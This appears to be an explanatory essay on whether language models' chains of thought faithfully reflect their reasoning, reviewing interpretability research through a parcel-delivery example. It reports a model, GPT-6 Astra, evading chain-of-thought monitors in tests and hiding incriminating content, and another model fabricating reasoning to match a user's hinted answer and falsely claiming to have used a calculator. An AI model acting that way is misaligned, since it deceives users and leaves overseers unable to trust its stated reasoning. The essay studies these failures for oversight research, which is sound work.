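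Skipped steps could still be a useful warning if models skip more when they have already settled on an answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) provides some evidence for this. It measured how confident three small models were in an answer before they wrote any reasoning. In its main example, Mistral-7B answering common-sense questions, greater confidence was associated with shorter chains that focused on the chosen answer and contained less argument against the alternatives. These chains were also more likely to support the answer the model had favoured before reasoning.

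This is a correlation that Wan and colleagues calculated from averages over groups of questions, so it may be a poor guide to a single chain. A model can also be confident for good reasons. If it has seen thousands of sentences about three-day deliveries, it may settle on Thursday at once and write very little. A skipped step may therefore suggest that the model had its answer early, but the reader can't tell from it whether the answer came from the post or from the customer.

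### What developers report about newer models

Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2025 or earlier. The developers of the most capable systems of 2026 publish some information, but it is usually about *monitorability*, which is how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect what the model is doing, especially misbehavior. An incomplete chain can still be useful for this. Barez and colleagues note that a monitor benefits as long as the model writes down some of its bad intentions.

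OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. The detailed report on the model calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text, and reports that it is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

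This doesn't measure how often Astra leaves out a premise or a hint. The evidence about evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade, and incriminating information is a special kind of content. A delivery time or a customer's expected day is hardly incriminating. But the report counts against the hope that chains of thought will become more informative as models improve. It also weakens the compression defence for incriminating content, because a model that controls what goes into its chain can leave something out for reasons other than lack of space.

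Similar doubts exist about Anthropic's models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a commentary on the company's report about that model, lists as its first concern that monitoring the chain of thought misses reasoning that never reaches the text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts are worried about the design of Astra, which repeatedly passes its internal work through the same layers, a technique called "looped" processing. Their main fear was that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. They were less worried that it made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow.

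### What the two sides share and where they differ

The two main papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and Barez and colleagues would still use them for communication and monitoring. Both groups want researchers to combine the text with tests of cause and effect. They also agree that how often models mention hints is a poor measure of faithfulness by itself. Barez and colleagues point out that a model could mention every hint and still fill the rest of its chain with steps that had no effect.

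Barez and colleagues disagree with Zaman and Srivastava about what a chain of thought must include to count as faithful. For Barez and colleagues, a chain that omits a decisive hint is unfaithful by definition. They accept Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of it dangerous. Zaman and Srivastava hold that a chain that matches part of the model's reasoning is faithful to that extent, even if it leaves out another part. No experiment will settle this disagreement, because it is partly about how to use the word "faithful".

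A practical disagreement remains about whether to train models to mention hints. Zaman and Srivastava fear that developers will teach models to report artificial cues instead of the influences that matter in ordinary use. Hase and Potts's results partly support both sides. Their training made a reader 35 percentage points more accurate at detecting a cue's influence, so models can learn to report much more than they do. But the improvement didn't extend to cues that count against an answer rather than for it. A model trained this way might report that it said "Thursday" because the customer expected that day, but not that it avoided "Friday" because the customer said he would be away.

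Compression is a more convincing defence for some omissions than for others. If a rationale leaves out the three-day limit but directs the customer to the post, he can look up the limit there and learn something about how the model reached its answer. If it leaves out his own message, the same check may give him an excellent reason to expect the parcel on Thursday, but he will learn nothing about why the model said so.

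## Testing inside the model for the unwritten step

A researcher with access to the model's internals can examine the run that produced the original sentence for evidence that the model used the three-day limit. Changing the prompt can't settle whether it did.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and recalculates them in a series of stages, called *layers*, before it picks each word or part of a word. *Interpretability* research tries to work out what these numbers stand for. For the parcel, it could produce three findings of increasing strength:

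- **The premise is decodable.** A program can read "three days" from the activations.
- **It is active at the right moment.** "Three days" appears after the model has processed "standard post" and before "Thursday" does.
- **Changing it changes the answer.** When the researcher replaces "three days" with "five days" inside the model, the answer becomes "By Saturday".

Only the last finding shows that the model relied on the limit. The words "standard post" might lead a model to represent a delivery time internally even if it then copies the customer's day.

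### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

It is easier to look for the answer than for a premise. Boppana and colleagues did this with two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly need recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, which needs graduate-level science. They took the chain of thought up to various points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

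1. They trained a *probe*, a small program that predicts the final answer from the activations.
2. They cut the chain off and made the model answer immediately.
3. They had another model read the text so far and report which answer it pointed to, if any.

On the MMLU questions, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, and the reader of the text caught up later. On GPQA, all three began near chance. The table shows the difference between how fast each internal method's accuracy rose and how fast the reader's did. A value near 0 means that the answer emerged in the text about as fast as it did inside the model.

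| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Immediate answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

In 215 of 522 chains that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for MMLU questions, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. One question was about the meaning of "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

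The instructions probably account for some of the difference, because they let the reader, but not the probe, decline to name an answer. But the immediate answers are harder to dismiss, because the model itself gave them. Written signs of doubt were also somewhat informative, as backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations were less than half as common in the consistently confident chains (0.020 per step, versus 0.045 in the others).

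An early answer shows only that the written sentence did not produce it, which is compatible with a harmless omission. Like a skipped step, an early answer doesn't identify a premise.

Reasoning seems to be worse when a model settles on its answer early. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, cut each chain at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point they asked the model for its answer several times and recorded how often it matched the final one. They called a chain *prematurely confident* if this agreement didn't rise steadily (a rank correlation with position below 0.4). They then used OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws in the chains of two 32-billion-parameter models. The table gives the average number of flaws per chain.

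| Questions | Prematurely confident | Gradually confident |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (law) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (multi-step stories) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large for common-sense questions and small for science and stories. It also appears among correctly answered CSQA questions, where 12.5% of the prematurely confident chains had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the rest, with the cut-off at 0.5.

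These counts are a blunt measure of gaps, though, because they include misread questions and contradictions as well as unsupported claims. The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the chain's own reasoning. In one chain, the model was asked what a man called James would dislike. It wrote that he would probably like option D, then chose A. It had given A at least 92% of the time from the first section of the chain onwards. The measure of premature confidence is also indirect, because a chain whose answers fluctuated at random would have a low correlation too. Gai and colleagues checked it against a second measure that gives more weight to early agreement, and the two classified at least 87% of chains the same way.

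A small training experiment gives a clearer example of a model writing reasons for an answer it reached without them. The task was to combine a few numbers into a sum that equals a target. During training, one version of a small model stopped writing reasoning and gave only the final sum. When Gai and colleagues told this version to explain its thinking on 100 problems, its accuracy was 59% and its written reasoning contained 169 flaws. A version that normally wrote out its reasoning scored 98%, with 2 flaws. A requested rationale may be especially likely to contain gaps if the model doesn't normally write out its reasoning, although one small model is thin evidence.

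### How an attribution graph works

A probe alone is not enough to find the route a model takes to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such routes in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed on an 18-layer model in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*.

A single unit in the network usually does many unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a *replacement model*. It imitates much of the original using *features*, which are units that are mostly inactive and often stand for something recognisable. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. The researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is active, so they call one that responds to mentions of Texas a "Texas" feature.

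For a given prompt, they then proceed as follows:

1. They run the replacement model and add *error nodes*, which make up the difference between its activations and the original's. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but their size shows how much the explanation leaves out.
2. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
3. They remove features and links that contribute little, and group similar features together. The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features led to which.
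4. They return to the original model, suppress or replace a group of features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The contribution in the second step is a simple product. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, write it as

A = a × w

where *a* is how active the earlier feature is and *w* is the strength of its effect on the later one. If a "standard post" feature had an activation of 4 and its link to a "three days" feature had a weight of 0.5 (invented figures), it would contribute 2.

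The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The fourth step tests that hypothesis, and the conclusion depends mostly on this test.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In the simplest case, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" without writing "Texas". It could have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

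In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin", but the "Dallas" features also linked directly to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the same prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

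In the parcel table's terms, this is a harmless omission. Dallas is in Texas, and the model used that fact without writing it. Because of the direct link, the fact may not have been the only influence on the answer, but the swap shows that its influence was enough to decide the answer. The swap also provides an example of the model using a bad premise, since the altered model answered as if Dallas were in California.

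A medical example is closer to an ordinary rationale. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked the model to name one other symptom to ask about. It answered "visual disturbances". Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although nobody had mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem. In the unaltered run, the model went on to explain that the symptoms suggested preeclampsia, so an explanation written after the answer can name the step that led to it.

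Other cases were less clear. For a tired, breathless man with swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, which would help distinguish between two possible heart conditions. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two.

### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main routes. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The two routes together give 95, but when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method.

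The schoolbook method is a good argument for 95, so this case belongs with the good arguments that the model did not use. Barez and colleagues class it as a shortcut that the explanation merely leaves out. That seems too lenient, because the explanation also describes carrying a 1, and the researchers found no such step. The explanation is partly right, though, because the model did combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit, much as described.

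A reader also can't find this kind of unfaithfulness by looking for gaps. The model's explanation in this case has none, since the written steps are enough to establish 95.

The same feature for 6 and 9 also appeared in texts that contain no explicit sum. In one, a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year. It reached 1995 partly by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998. The text states neither the calculation nor the journal's starting date, which the calculation depends on.

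### Working backwards from a hint

In the third case, the model had to work out the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user said he had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

According to the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and from the 5 that the model was about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model consistently produced a chain that ended at the new answer. In a similar test with the square root of 0.64, which the model can work out, it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

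The cosine of 23,423 is about 0.76 if the number is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees, so 0.8 is wrong either way. This case belongs in the "no support at all" cell of the parcel table, with the model that copied Thursday when the post gave no ground for it. The written argument has no gap between 0.8 and 4, so a judge that checks only whether each conclusion follows would pass it. But the argument lacks support for the 0.8 itself, and Ennis would call that support a back-up.

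When the user suggested no answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model was probably guessing, but that it might have done something their method can't detect.

### Steps a model could put into words

The three cases are hand-picked successes, so they don't show how often an unwritten step can be found. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested larger sets of prompts on newer Claude models. Its method, the *Jacobian lens*, looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the paper for a general audience.

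For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations would affect the last layer, both at that point in the text and later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 passages:

J = average of ∂(last layer) / ∂(this layer)

Multiplying a layer's activations by J and then applying the model's final step for choosing words gives a ranked list of the words that such activations tend to make the model say across many contexts. Averaging across contexts matters because it picks out words the model could say if the occasion arose, as well as those it is about to say.

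With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the model's middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" there changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers repeated this on 50 prompts, each with one known unwritten step, using a random replacement of the same kind each time. The top answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

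Swapping the step took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of its depth. This suggests that the swap was not simply replacing some "8" already contained in the internal pattern for "spider". The values also appeared in order when Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, with 21 reaching the top of the lens's list first, then 42, and finally 49. Separate interventions confirmed that each value mattered at about the depth where it appeared.

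The third and strongest finding is therefore obtainable, at least for short factual questions. The same study shows how much the first finding can mislead. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the language inside the model, for example from Spanish to French. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The word "Spanish" was readable in both tasks, but only naming the author depended on it.

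They built a second detector for the unwritten steps without the lens, by averaging the activations from many prompts that implied the same step. They then split each average into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The lens part made up only about 10% to 15% of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 cases. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the lens part fixed. A probe that finds "three days" may therefore be responding mostly to activity that has little effect on the answer.

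The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model can use information in a form that the lens doesn't pick up. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, it broke its own lines at about the right point, so it must have kept track of their length in some way. But the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties made no difference. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

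In the parcel example, a model that has seen thousands of delivery messages in training might apply a three-day limit as automatically as it breaks lines. The limit would then affect the answer without appearing among the words the model is ready to output. It might appear when someone asks "How long does standard post take?", but that would be a different task.

The researchers suppressed the words that the lens ranked highest and gave the model school maths problems. Performance fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They interpret this to mean that a model that writes a step down no longer has to hold it internally. If so, the lens should be most useful for finding the steps that a rationale leaves out.

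### Comparing a whole chain with the activity behind it

All of these tests concern one short answer, but a chain of thought can run to thousands of words, and tracing every word would take a lot of computation. Shen and colleagues' detector, CIE-Scorer, traces only a few words in each sentence. It first discards words that the model was nearly certain to write. It then replaces each remaining word with an alternative, has the model finish the sentence again, and measures how much the sentence and the model's next predictions change. It keeps the words with the largest effects and builds a small attribution graph around them.

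The detector then makes two maps of the chain. One represents each sentence by a summary of its attribution graph, and the other by its average activations at one middle layer. Both maps link each sentence to the next and to later ones, with stronger links to later sentences that are similar. The unfaithfulness score is the distance between the two maps, measured by how much the sentences and links of one would have to change to turn it into the other.

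Shen and colleagues report that CIE-Scorer did better than existing detectors on four sets of questions from FaithCoT-Bench. This result is limited by the benchmark's labels, which come from annotators who saw only the text, so a detector that looks inside the model could be marked wrong when it is right. The map that represents the written text also consists of activations, so the score compares two summaries of the model's internal activity rather than comparing that activity with what the sentences mean.

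Even an accurate score would be a single number for the whole chain. A researcher might use it to pick out the parcel rationale for closer study, but she couldn't tell from it whether the rationale left out a delivery time or the customer's message.

### Premises that match no sentence

Even if the attribution graph for the parcel sentence shows no feature for "standard post takes at most three days", the model could still have used that premise. In the Dallas case, the model used the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The first fact shows up as an active "Texas" feature. The second has no feature of its own in the simplified graph, but lies in the links by which "Texas" and "capital" lead to "Austin".

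Chalmers makes a related distinction between attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, and standing ones, which it would encode in its *weights*, the fixed strengths of its connections. A three-day limit could be a standing belief, so that the model goes directly from "Monday" and "standard post" to "Thursday". This picture fits Hitchcock's view, in which the general rule takes the model from the reasons to the conclusion and is not a further premise. To test for such a rule, a researcher has to change its inputs. Replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday" inside the model should produce "Friday", as replacing Texas with California produced Sacramento.

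If the rule is spread over many links, some of which also serve other purposes, there may be no definite answer to whether it is "three days", "three working days" or "usually three days". The model's behaviour on different inputs could rule out some of these wordings, but two wordings that agree on every case the model can handle would describe the rule equally well.

Finding the right concept isn't enough either, as Chalmers warned. The Jacobian lens reads out single words or parts of words, so it could show "three" and "days" without showing what lasts three days. Numbers are especially awkward. In a test of whether one swap would work across many different questions, swaps of countries succeeded most often, while swaps of number words did poorly. Either the model handles small numbers in a way the lens doesn't capture, or the lens reads them from slightly the wrong place.

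Attribution graphs don't explain why a model draws on one part of its input rather than another, which is what we need to know in the parcel case. A mechanism called *attention* determines which earlier words a model draws on, and the method takes the attention patterns from the original run as given. Lindsey and colleagues could therefore show that the 0.8 came from the user's 4, but not why the model attended to the 4. A graph for the parcel might likewise show that "Thursday" came from the customer's message without explaining why the model used the message instead of the dispatch record.

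They also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. Nearly every prompt involved several routes at once. None of the experiments described here took a rationale with a gap and tested which of several candidate premises the model had used. The cleanest results come from questions with a one-word answer and a single known step, which are much easier to test than a rationale in which nobody knows what is missing. A company that rents its model from another company usually can't examine the model's activations.

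### What a result would license

Suppose the shop does have access, and its researcher looks for the three-day limit in the run that produced the parcel sentence. The table shows what she could conclude from each result.

| Test | If positive | If negative |
|---|---|---|
| A probe or lens finds "three days" | The information was available, but the model may not have used it | Very little, since the limit may be in a form the method misses |
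| A graph links "standard post" to "Thursday" through "three days" | The limit is a good candidate, which an intervention should test | Little, unless the graph accounts for most of the answer in some other way |
| Replacing "three days" with "five days" changes the answer to Saturday | The model relied on the limit, at least in part | Some evidence against reliance, if the replacement worked as intended |

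A successful intervention is stronger evidence than a failed one, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a swap changes the answer in 70% of the cases where the model uses the step, which was the overall success rate for Sonnet 4.5, and in 5% of the cases where it doesn't (an invented figure). A researcher who starts out 50% confident that the model used the step should be about 93% confident after a successful swap and 24% confident after a failed one.

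The answer has to change in the way she predicted. If replacing "three days" makes the model answer "Tuesday" or write nonsense, she may only have disrupted the model. She should also replace unrelated concepts with equal strength, to rule out the possibility that any replacement would change the answer. Some replacements in the Dallas case had to be stronger than others, particularly when the new place was not a US state. Stronger replacements make the altered run less like anything the model would do by itself.

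A negative result is much more useful when a test of a rival explanation comes back positive. If replacing the three-day limit inside the model doesn't change the answer, but replacing the customer's "Thursday" with "Wednesday" there changes it to "By Wednesday", she has good reason to think that the model copied the customer's day. If both replacements change the answer, both the limit and the customer's day contributed, and the rationale leaves out both, though only the limit supports its conclusion.
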